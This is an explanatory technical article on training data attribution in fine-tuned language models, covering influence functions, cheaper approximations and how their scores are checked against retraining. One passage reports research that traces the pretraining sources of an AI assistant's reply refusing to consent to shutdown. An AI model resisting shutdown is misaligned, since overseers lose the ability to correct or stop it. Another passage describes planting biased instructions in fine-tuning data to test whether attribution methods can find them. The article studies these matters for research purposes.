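# When Cheap First-Order Influence Approximations Are Trustworthy in Fine-Tuned Language Models

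## Influence scores and how they are made cheap

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. It usually starts by asking how the model's output on a chosen input would differ if one example had been missing from the training set. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare. Doing this for every example in a training set of *n* examples takes *n* further training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Researchers therefore estimate the difference from quantities they can compute on the existing model. The estimate for a single example is its influence score, and the query is the input and output whose loss they want to explain.

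Most influence scores are based on the influence function, a tool from 1970s robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) adapted to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The exact form assumes conditions that neural networks violate, and for a language model it needs a matrix too large to store. In practice, people use one of several approximations that require less compute.

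### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, written as one long vector θ. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted each token, and is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

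The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training is a long series of parameter updates. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that also rescales each parameter's step based on that parameter's recent gradients.

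Training happens in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict general text. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, today's leading models have over a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on a much smaller and narrower dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers.

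Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, updates far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which updates all of them. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and add a trainable correction BA to it. The matrix B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank *r*. A weight matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 correction to it has 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

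Thinking Machines reports that LoRA reaches the same loss as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, but falls behind once the dataset exceeds what the added matrices can hold. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Models with the same loss can still differ, though. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two procedures produce weight matrices with very different structures. An influence method that works on LoRA runs may therefore behave differently on full fine-tuning, and vice versa.

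### What people use the scores for

Influence scores can be used to find bad data. An example with a wrong label tends to have a large influence on its own loss, because the rest of the data does not support that label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam-classification set of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking emails in order of this self-influence. Checking in this order led to better repairs than checking at random or starting with the emails of highest loss. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the unaltered MNIST handwritten digits in the same way and judged 16 of the top 20 images mislabelled or ambiguous.

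Influence scores can also be used to select training data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on general instructions, with summarising conversations as the target task. At every step they scored the examples in the batch against held-out summaries and discarded the lower-scoring half. The best variant, which ranked examples separately in each layer, brought perplexity on the target task (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) to 5.11, compared with 6.31 when using all the data. Under LoRA the figures were 4.87 and 6.31. The scores clearly carried information about the target task, but this kind of gain doesn't show whether they match the effect of retraining without a given example.

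Attribution can also help explain an output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the pretraining passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed the influences on pretrained models, so the result leaves out whatever fine-tuning contributed.

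A method that works well for one of these jobs may not work well for the others. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on data selection, on filtering toxic or biased examples, and on tracing facts to their sources. No method performed best on all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

### The influence function, step by step

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the *n* training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameter vector that minimises it. Now give one training example *z* a little extra weight ε:

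$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

θ̂(ε) is the original model when ε = 0. When ε = −1/*n*, the extra term cancels *z*'s share of the average, so θ̂(ε) is the model trained without *z*. Both results are exact, and the approximation comes from estimating how θ̂(ε) changes as ε moves away from zero.

At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so the reweighted optimum satisfies

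$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Write Δ for the movement θ̂(ε) − θ̂, and H for the Hessian of R at θ̂, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. Replacing both gradients by their straight-line approximations around θ̂ gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

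Two terms now drop out. The first, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The other is ε∇²L(z,θ̂)Δ, a product of two small quantities. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z,θ̂), and multiplying by the inverse of H yields the response of the parameters:

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last step carries this over to the query *q*. A small movement Δ changes the query's loss by roughly the query's gradient times Δ, so the influence of *z* on *q*, per unit of added weight, is

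$$I(z,q) = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying I(z,q) by −1/*n* gives a prediction of the leave-one-out effect, the actual change in the query's loss when the model trains without *z*. A positive I(z,q) means more weight on *z* raises the query's loss, so the example is harmful to that query. The opposite sign convention is also common. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a positive score to mean that the example reinforces the behaviour.

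The two gradients measure whether the losses on the training example and the query are sensitive to the same parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian between them as the resistance of the other training points. Where the training loss curves steeply, one example can shift the parameters only a little because the rest of the data holds them in place. The same gradient moves the parameters much further along a nearly flat direction, where the other examples offer little resistance.

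The argument needs a unique minimum because otherwise θ̂(ε) could refer to any of several reweighted optima. Convergence makes ∇R(θ̂) zero. An invertible Hessian permits the division, and a small change justifies using linear approximations and dropping the product.

Neural networks make all four requirements hard to meet. As Grosse and colleagues explain, a network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good optima, and its Hessian can be singular, meaning that some directions have no curvature and the inverse does not exist. Training also normally stops before convergence, where some curvatures may even be negative. The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies a direction of curvature 0.0001 by about 99 instead of 10,000. This keeps the arithmetic stable but slightly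 changes the question being asked about the model. Damping does not address the requirement of a small change. Removing a whole group of examples can move the optimum far enough to make the first-order prediction inaccurate, so *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction.

### A model of three numbers

A simple example has one parameter, θ, and a training set of 1, 2 and 6. Let the loss on a number *x* be ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1.

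At θ = 3, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing 6 sets ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ changes by −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, to 2. The true value is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The actual change is therefore −1.5, and the first-order prediction is two thirds of that.

Every assumption except the small change holds perfectly here, so the whole error comes from the size of the change. Solving for the optimum exactly gives

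$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) - 3 = \frac{3\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and the influence function keeps only the numerator. The denominator is the curvature of the reweighted objective. Taking away one number in three takes away a third of the curvature, the remaining two hold the mean less firmly, and it moves further than the formula allows for. That missing piece is the product ε∇²L(z,θ̂)Δ from the derivation.

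When one of *n* numbers is removed, the true change in their mean is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the first-order estimate. With 10,000 numbers, the estimate is too small by one part in ten thousand. If *k* numbers are removed at once, the factor becomes *n*/(*n* − *k*), so the estimate for removing half the data is half the true change, regardless of the dataset's size.

### Why nobody computes the exact formula for a large model

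The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which take up about four million terabytes at four bytes each, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. LoRA reduces the number of parameters to score, an approach Deng and colleagues describe as increasingly popular, but the size of the Hessian still grows with the square of that number. According to Thinking Machines, rank-1 LoRA on a model with eight billion parameters trains about three million parameters, whose Hessian would still take up about 36 terabytes. At rank 256, on the feed-forward layers alone, LoRA trains 490 million parameters, and the Hessian would take up nearly a million terabytes.

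The score needs only the product of H⁻¹ with the query's gradient, so there is no need to write out the matrix itself. Koh and Liang computed this product with iterative methods that repeatedly multiply the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as much compute each time as a gradient. The resulting H⁻¹ product can be reused to score every training example against that query. This is still slow for large language models. Grosse and colleagues report that accurate results often take thousands of iterations for a single query.

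Computing influence scores also requires a separate gradient for each training example, with one entry per model parameter. This is manageable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but not for a pretraining corpus, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of theirs.

### Four shortcuts

The most drastic saving is to drop the curvature, which means replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix. This leaves the gradient dot product:

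$$-\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient dot product can also be justified without assuming that the model is at a minimum or that training has converged. A single plain gradient step on *z* moves the parameters by −η∇L(z,θ), which to first order changes the query's loss by η times the expression above. The dot product therefore estimates how one more step on *z* would change the query's loss at the current parameters. It leaves out how further training on the rest of the data would counteract that change, which the Hessian accounts for.

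Omitting the inverse Hessian can change how examples rank. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and the training loss has curvature 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. One training example has gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 1). Ignoring the shared minus sign, the dot product scores them 10 and 1. Including the inverse Hessian changes the scores to 0.1 and 1, which reverses the order.

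Koh and Liang saw this in a logistic regression that classified handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative, and the labels alone determined the sign. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

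A less drastic option is to approximate the curvature with a matrix simple enough to invert. EK-FAC does this by treating each layer separately and building its curvature from two small factors. Such methods are no longer limited to small models. Liu and colleagues used four GPUs to run EK-FAC on compressed gradients, as well as the gradient dot product, on a model with 110 billion parameters.

Another shortcut is to compute everything at the final checkpoint, which ignores the effects of example order, learning rate and optimizer on training. TracIn instead adds up gradient dot products over several checkpoints.

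The last shortcut replaces gradients with hidden states, the vectors of activations inside the network, and scores a training example by how similar its vector is to the query's. Quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?* lists similarity between the model's representations among the established families of attribution methods. This approach is loosely related to the gradient dot product. In a linear layer, at a single token position, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the layer's inputs multiplied by the dot product of the error signals backpropagated from the loss. Comparing hidden states keeps something like the first factor but omits the second, so the score does not depend on what the model got wrong.

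### The right size and the right order

Any of these scores can be trustworthy in two senses. The first is that its size is accurate, so if it predicts that removing an example will raise the query's loss by 0.2, retraining without the example raises the loss by 0.2. The second is that the scores rank the examples correctly, so the examples with the highest scores are the ones whose removal matters most.

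The three numbers show how much the answers can differ. For example, the trained model has a loss of 0.5 on a query of 4.

| Number removed | Change in the mean: actual | Predicted | Change in the query's loss: actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| 6 | −1.50 | −1.00 | +2.63 | +1.00 |

Every predicted change in the mean is too small by the same factor, so the predictions are still in the right order. The predicted changes in the loss are also in the right order, but they are wrong by different amounts, one too large and two too small, because the formula makes a second linear approximation, this time of the query's curved loss.

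The formula fails if the query is 3.2, which the model already fits almost perfectly. The query's gradient is then close to zero, so the change in its loss depends mainly on the curvature. The formula predicts that removing 1 would lower the loss by 0.13 and removing 2 would lower it by 0.07. Both removals actually raise it, by 0.30 and 0.025, so the formula gets both the signs and the order wrong.

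Some faults distort only the size of the predicted effects. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, the predictions considerably overstated the effect of removing examples. Smoothing the corner for the calculation brought the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95. In their analysis of unfinished training, the leftover gradient ∇R near a minimum adds roughly the same shift to the parameter change for every training example, which distorts the absolute numbers but largely preserves the comparison between examples.

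The usual tests do not detect such faults, because a correlation stays the same if every score doubles. In their own test, Liu and colleagues removed each of 50 training sequences in turn, replayed the training run and compared the resulting loss changes with the scores by Spearman correlation. This measure uses only rank order, so scores a hundred times too large could still get a perfect result.

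Many uses of influence scores require only the correct order. Checking the most suspicious labels first is one example, and discarding the lower-scoring half of each batch is another. Deleting every harmful example also requires the correct signs, which a correct order does not guarantee. The size of the scores matters most when they replace retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi propose erasing harmful examples from a trained model by adding the predicted parameter change directly to its weights. If that prediction has the right direction but half the right size, about half of the examples' effect stays in the model.

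## What an influence score should be checked against

The effect of removing an example depends on how one removes it. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and anyone who retrains without the example must either repeat those choices or make new ones. They must also decide whether to remove one example or many, and whether to rerun all of training or a single step. These decisions lead to different targets for an influence score, and a score can predict one target well and another badly.

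### Four targets

Let f(S, ξ) be the query's loss after training on the dataset S with seed ξ. The seed stands for every random choice in the run, including the starting values of any parameters not already trained, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. D is the full training set, and *z* is the example to remove.

The average leave-one-out effect is the difference between two expected losses:

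$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(D\setminus z,\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(D,\xi)]$$

This is what leaving out *z* would do, on average, to someone training a new model.

The single-run effect uses the same seed ξ₀ on both sides:

$$f(D\setminus z,\xi_0)-f(D,\xi_0)$$

An influence score concerns how one particular model would have turned out without the training example *z*. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls predicting such effects single-model attribution. Checking a score requires holding the rest of the training run constant, but reshuffling the remaining examples after deleting one changes every batch. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* (2026) avoids this by shrinking the batch that contained the deleted example from eight examples to seven and keeping all the other batches the same.

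The one-step effect involves no retraining. Suppose *z* is in a batch of *b* examples at step *t*. Under plain gradient descent, deleting its contribution immediately changes the query's loss, to first order, by

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t+1})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

This is the target the gradient dot product estimates most directly. The tail-patch test works in the opposite direction. At the end of training, it takes one extra step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much more probable the query's output becomes.

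The last target is the effect of removing a random subset, often half of the data. When examples are redundant, this effect can differ from what one would predict from the leave-one-out effects. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both erases the fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests this on a small transformer that learns chains of relations, where several groups of training data teach the same relation. An additive model fitted to 1,024 retraining outcomes had a typical error of 1.18 in log probability when one group was missing, and 2.74 when every group that taught a needed relation was missing. A model that allowed the groups to interact roughly halved both errors.

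### Error that no method can remove

Let f̂(S) be a method's prediction of the query's loss after training on S. Ilyas and Engstrom split its expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S,\xi))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(S)-\mathbb{E}_\xi f(S,\xi)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_\xi f(S,\xi)$$

The squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome is the reducible error, which a better method could bring to zero. The variance between seeds is the irreducible error, which is the same for every method. If the loss averages 2.00 across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, a prediction of 2.02 has a reducible error of 0.0004 and an irreducible error of 0.0001.

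With a fixed seed the irreducible error is zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible. A method that predicts every run perfectly also predicts the average perfectly, because one can average its predictions over seeds, but a method can get the average right and every individual run wrong. Even with a fixed seed, the outcome can still be hard to predict, because in unstable training a slight change in an example's weight can lead to a very different model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict their method to training that responds smoothly to such changes. Its predictions are close to perfect when little data changes.

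For the average effect, seed variance decides how many runs the check needs. Suppose removing *z* raises the loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. One run on each side gives a difference with a standard deviation of 0.014, which is fourteen times the effect. With *m* independent runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.01\sqrt{2/m}$$

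With 800 runs on each side, it falls to 0.0005, half the size of the effect. The 800 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but checking a thousand examples would still take about 800,000 runs.

Using the same seeds on both sides can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, because the noise that the paired runs share cancels out. If their losses have a correlation of 0.99, eight pairs achieve the same standard error as 800 independent runs on each side. The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* used 50 paired seeds to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024, which took 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small. The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF, which stores compressed gradients, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind.

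### How noisy leave-one-out effects are

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated each leave-one-out effect as a random quantity. They trained ten models with an example and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. Their training sets had only 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they could run a t-test on every pair of training and test images. A low p-value means that the effect can be distinguished from noise.

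When the initial weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 on pure noise, and 0.69 is above that, so these p-values are a rough index of noise, not literal probabilities. They still suggest that the initial weights were the larger source of variation and that noise hid the effect for most pairs of photographs.

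Nguyen and colleagues also compared the measured effects with several scores. On the digits, neither influence functions nor gradient dot products correlated with leave-one-out retraining, even after averaging over runs, but both correlated with the effect of one additional training step on the example. These scores were therefore informative about a small local change to the model, not about retraining. The proximal Bregman response function, which reweights an example while holding the model near its trained state, is another local target. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating scores only on pairs whose measured effect is stable across runs, though such pairs were rare.

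Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about leave-one-out tests in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, then predicted the effect of removing an example by unrolling, which follows a small change in that example's weight through every training step. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero for individual retraining runs but approached 0.9 when the measurements were averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without the example had independent seeds. Ten runs on each side may have been too few for Nguyen and colleagues to see such agreement, but the tasks and scores also differed, so the two results do not settle whether leave-one-out tests are reliable for larger models.

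### Effects on the whole distribution

A training example can affect more than the average outcome. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a model from a distribution, and define distributional attribution as predicting how that distribution changes with the data. Mean influence is the change in the average outcome, variance influence is the change in the spread of outcomes, and Wasserstein influence is how far the outcomes would have to move to turn the original distribution into the new one.

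The choice of measure affects which training data look important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by each measure, using actual retraining to compute influence. The top tenths by mean and Wasserstein influence shared 47% of their subsets on the concrete data and 54% on handwritten digits. The top tenths by mean and variance influence shared 8% and 11%, about what chance would produce.

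*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why averages may not settle which data to delete. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will train once may prefer the reliable gain, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should prefer the occasional large one.

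Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell, using a hypothesis test on the outcome of a training run, whether the example was in the data. They summarise this as μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the outcomes with and without the example. In the earlier case of a 0.001 effect and a seed standard deviation of 0.01, μ is 0.1 if the losses follow a bell curve. A test on one run with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the removal only about 6% of the time, compared with about 91% at μ = 3.

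Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs, so F-INE estimates it from gradient dot products collected during a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B, its scores varied 64% less across three training runs than those of LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. This stability is useful but doesn't imply accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on digits, the average p-value was 0.003 for cosine similarity between gradients and 0.33 for the retraining effects themselves, and they regard such similarity scores as overconfident.

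### Influence functions without convexity

The usual derivation of the influence function assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reach the same formula by following the training process. Reduce the weight of *z* by a small amount ε throughout training, and let *r*ₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step *t* change with ε. Differentiating the gradient descent update gives

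$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where Hₜ is the Hessian at that step. With random batches, noisy estimates take the place of the Hessian and the gradient.

At every step, the reduced weight on *z* pushes the parameters a little further from their original path, while the curvature of the loss pulls them back. In one dimension, with constant gradient *g* and curvature *h*, the push and the pull balance when *r* = *g*/*h*. In many dimensions they balance when H*r* = ∇L(z,θ), so

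$$r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This is the influence function's parameter response, with a positive sign because ε now reduces the weight. The argument allows each run to settle in its own minimum, and the formula predicts how that minimum moves. Adding the predicted shift to each of many trained models gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining without *z* would produce.

The proof replaces convexity with weaker conditions. The step size must shrink towards zero, slowly enough for training to reach a local minimum, and the nonzero curvatures there must stay clearly above zero. The gradient of *z* must also have no component along flat directions, because nothing would pull the parameters back along them and *r* would grow without limit. The formula then inverts the Hessian only along the curved directions. In the experiment on concrete, the correlation between unrolling's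 predictions and those of influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and was higher with smaller steps.

A second proof models trained networks as draws from a Boltzmann distribution rather than following individual training steps. In this distribution, networks with lower loss are more probable. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, the influence function becomes the best small shift for turning the networks trained with *z* into those trained without it.

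Both results describe what happens after many training steps, but fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data. In the one-dimensional case with η*h* = 0.001, *r* has covered only 10% of the distance to *g*/*h* after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

### The linear datamodeling score

The most common retraining test removes random subsets, which have larger effects than single examples and are therefore easier to measure. Its result is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Computing it takes four steps:

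1. Choose a drop fraction and draw many random subsets of that size to remove.
2. Retrain without each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the query's average loss.
3. Predict the change in loss for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual losses, then average over queries.

Take a training set of four examples, A to D. A method predicts that removing them one at a time would change the query's loss by +0.5, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. With a drop fraction of one half there are six possible subsets:

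| Removed | Predicted change | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +0.7 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| A, C | +0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A, D | +0.4 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| B, C | +0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 5 |
| B, D | +0.1 | 5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.0 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the LDS for this query is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89.

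A high LDS can hide serious mistakes at the top of the ranking. If the effects of examples simply add up, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual losses over random subsets of fixed size equals the correlation between scores and true effects across all the training examples. Suppose removing any one of 9,990 examples changes the loss by 0.001, up for half of them and down for the other half, while removing any one of ten others raises it by 0.005. A method that scores the 9,990 correctly and gives the ten a score of zero gets an LDS of about 0.99. A method that scores only the ten correctly and gives everything else zero gets about 0.15, even though it is the better choice for finding the most influential examples.

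Real methods are usually less extreme. On GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* reports that methods with a higher LDS also tended to do better on the tail-patch test, which uses only the top-ranked examples, except for RepSim, which compares hidden states. But the LDS did not reliably separate the best methods. LoRIF had a higher LDS than LoGRA, yet removing the 128 top-ranked blocks out of 232,585 raised perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGRA's, a difference well within the uncertainty from ten queries.

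Checking the top of a ranking requires removing the top examples and retraining. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) includes among its measures the brittleness test, which counts how many of these examples must be removed before the model's prediction flips.

### Proxy tests

Many evaluations avoid retraining and instead check whether the top-ranked examples look relevant, for example because they share the query's class or state the fact it asks about. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, describes tools for computing the LDS from hundreds of retraining runs and, for models too large for that, measuring how well a method retrieves synthetic facts that logically entail the query's answer.

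A proxy test can favor the wrong score. A test that checks whether the top-ranked training examples share the test example's class would give a perfect result to Koh and Liang's score without the Hessian, because the sign of that score depended only on the labels. Checking whether the top-ranked passages state a given fact has a similar weakness. Removing a passage that states the fact may change very little if the model already learned the fact in pretraining or if ten other passages repeat it.

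*LoRIF* reports that relevance ratings and the tail-patch test ranked RepSim and LoGRA in opposite orders on OLMo-3-7B. A language model rated how relevant each method's top example was to the query on a scale from 1 to 5, and RepSim averaged 2.83 and LoGRA 2.49. On the tail-patch test, RepSim scored 0.144 and LoGRA 0.546. The tail-patch test is only a one-step substitute for retraining, but unlike the relevance rating, it measures a change in the model.

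Planted data give a stronger proxy, because retraining can establish their effect as a group. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden and 50 biased against abortion to a fine-tuning set. The resulting model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained on the clean data. F-INE placed over 60% of the Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, while LESS placed 44% there. Both clearly beat the 20% expected by chance. The test does not show which of the 50 instructions mattered most, or what removing any one of them would do.

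### Seed variance in fine-tuning

Separate pretraining runs start from different random weights, and influence rankings from one run may not hold in another. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model avoid this source of variation, but data order and dropout still vary, and LoRA initializes its A matrix randomly.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much noise remains. They retrained models on random halves of the data, using 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The median of this ratio, λ, was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, 0.19 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.39 for fine-tuned GPT-2. Every GPT-2 run started from the same checkpoint, and the seed controlled only data order and dropout. The models and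 tasks also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

Seed noise lowers the measured LDS even when the predictions are perfect. With *R* seeds per subset, it multiplies the ordinary correlation by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

and has a similar effect on the rank correlation. At these median ratios, a single seed would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.48 for the image classifier, 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for BERT. Five seeds, a common choice, would bring these up to 0.77, 0.96 and 0.98. Random-subset tests of fine-tuned models are therefore fairly clean even with few seeds.

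Leave-one-out tests remain noisy because one example has a far smaller effect than half the dataset. BERT's training pool had 50,000 examples. If their effects are additive, the variance between random halves is 12,500 times the variance between single removals. The ratio of seed variance to effect variance, 0.19 for halves, then becomes about 2,400 for single examples, so the seed noise has a standard deviation about 49 times that of the effects. Nguyen and colleagues also found substantial noise when they adapted a vision transformer with LoRA. With the initial weights fixed and only the batches varying, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects was 0.79 on the digits, compared with 0.025 for a small convolutional network.

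This remaining variance can change which individual examples rank highest. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on 236 texts, half of them Wikipedia passages about animal welfare. They did this five times, each with a different data order, and used MAGIC to score each text's influence on questions about animal welfare. In every run, the scores correctly ordered the effects of removing five test subsets, though this is a coarse check. The ten most influential texts were always animal-welfare passages, but which passages made the top ten varied. One about a restaurant chain's use of eggs from caged hens did so in four of the five runs, and several others did so in three. A single run therefore identified the influential group, but could not establish which of its members would rank highest in another run.

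## Why early tests found influence functions unreliable

Koh and Liang's 2017 evidence that influence functions can predict the effects of retraining a deep network came from one image classifier with 2,600 parameters. Over the next six years, other researchers tried larger networks and mostly got poor results, but they disagreed about the cause. Most of these experiments trained small networks from random weights, so it is unclear which failures carry over to fine-tuned language models.

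### From 150 flowers to ImageNet

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with Iris, a dataset small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. It has 150 flowers of three species, each described by four measurements. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, chose the test flower with the highest loss, and compared predicted and actual effects for the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

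Basu and colleagues measured the actual effects by deleting one flower from the training set and training for another 7,500 steps from the existing parameters. This is warm-start retraining, while cold-start retraining begins again from the initial weights. They found that the two methods gave similar parameters and similar correlations.

When Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units using weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, it was 0.51, and they had to add damping because the Hessian was singular. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a network eight layers deep also did considerably worse than a shallow one. Deeper networks had more sharply curved losses, which the researchers thought made the first-order approximation less accurate. Stronger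 weight decay reduced the curvature of a deep network's loss and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

Influence estimates for Koh and Liang's small classifier, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, were again accurate, but only for the 100 training images with the highest scores. Correlations were much lower for 100 images near the 30th percentile. Correlations also varied by test image, from 0.38 to 0.92.

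For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues deleted each of the 40 most influential images in turn and continued training for 6% of the original steps. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss.

| Network | MNIST: highest loss | MNIST: median loss | MNIST: highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10: highest loss | CIFAR-10: median loss | CIFAR-10: highest loss, no weight decay |
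|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The deeper networks generally did worse, but weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 items has a standard deviation of 0.16, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

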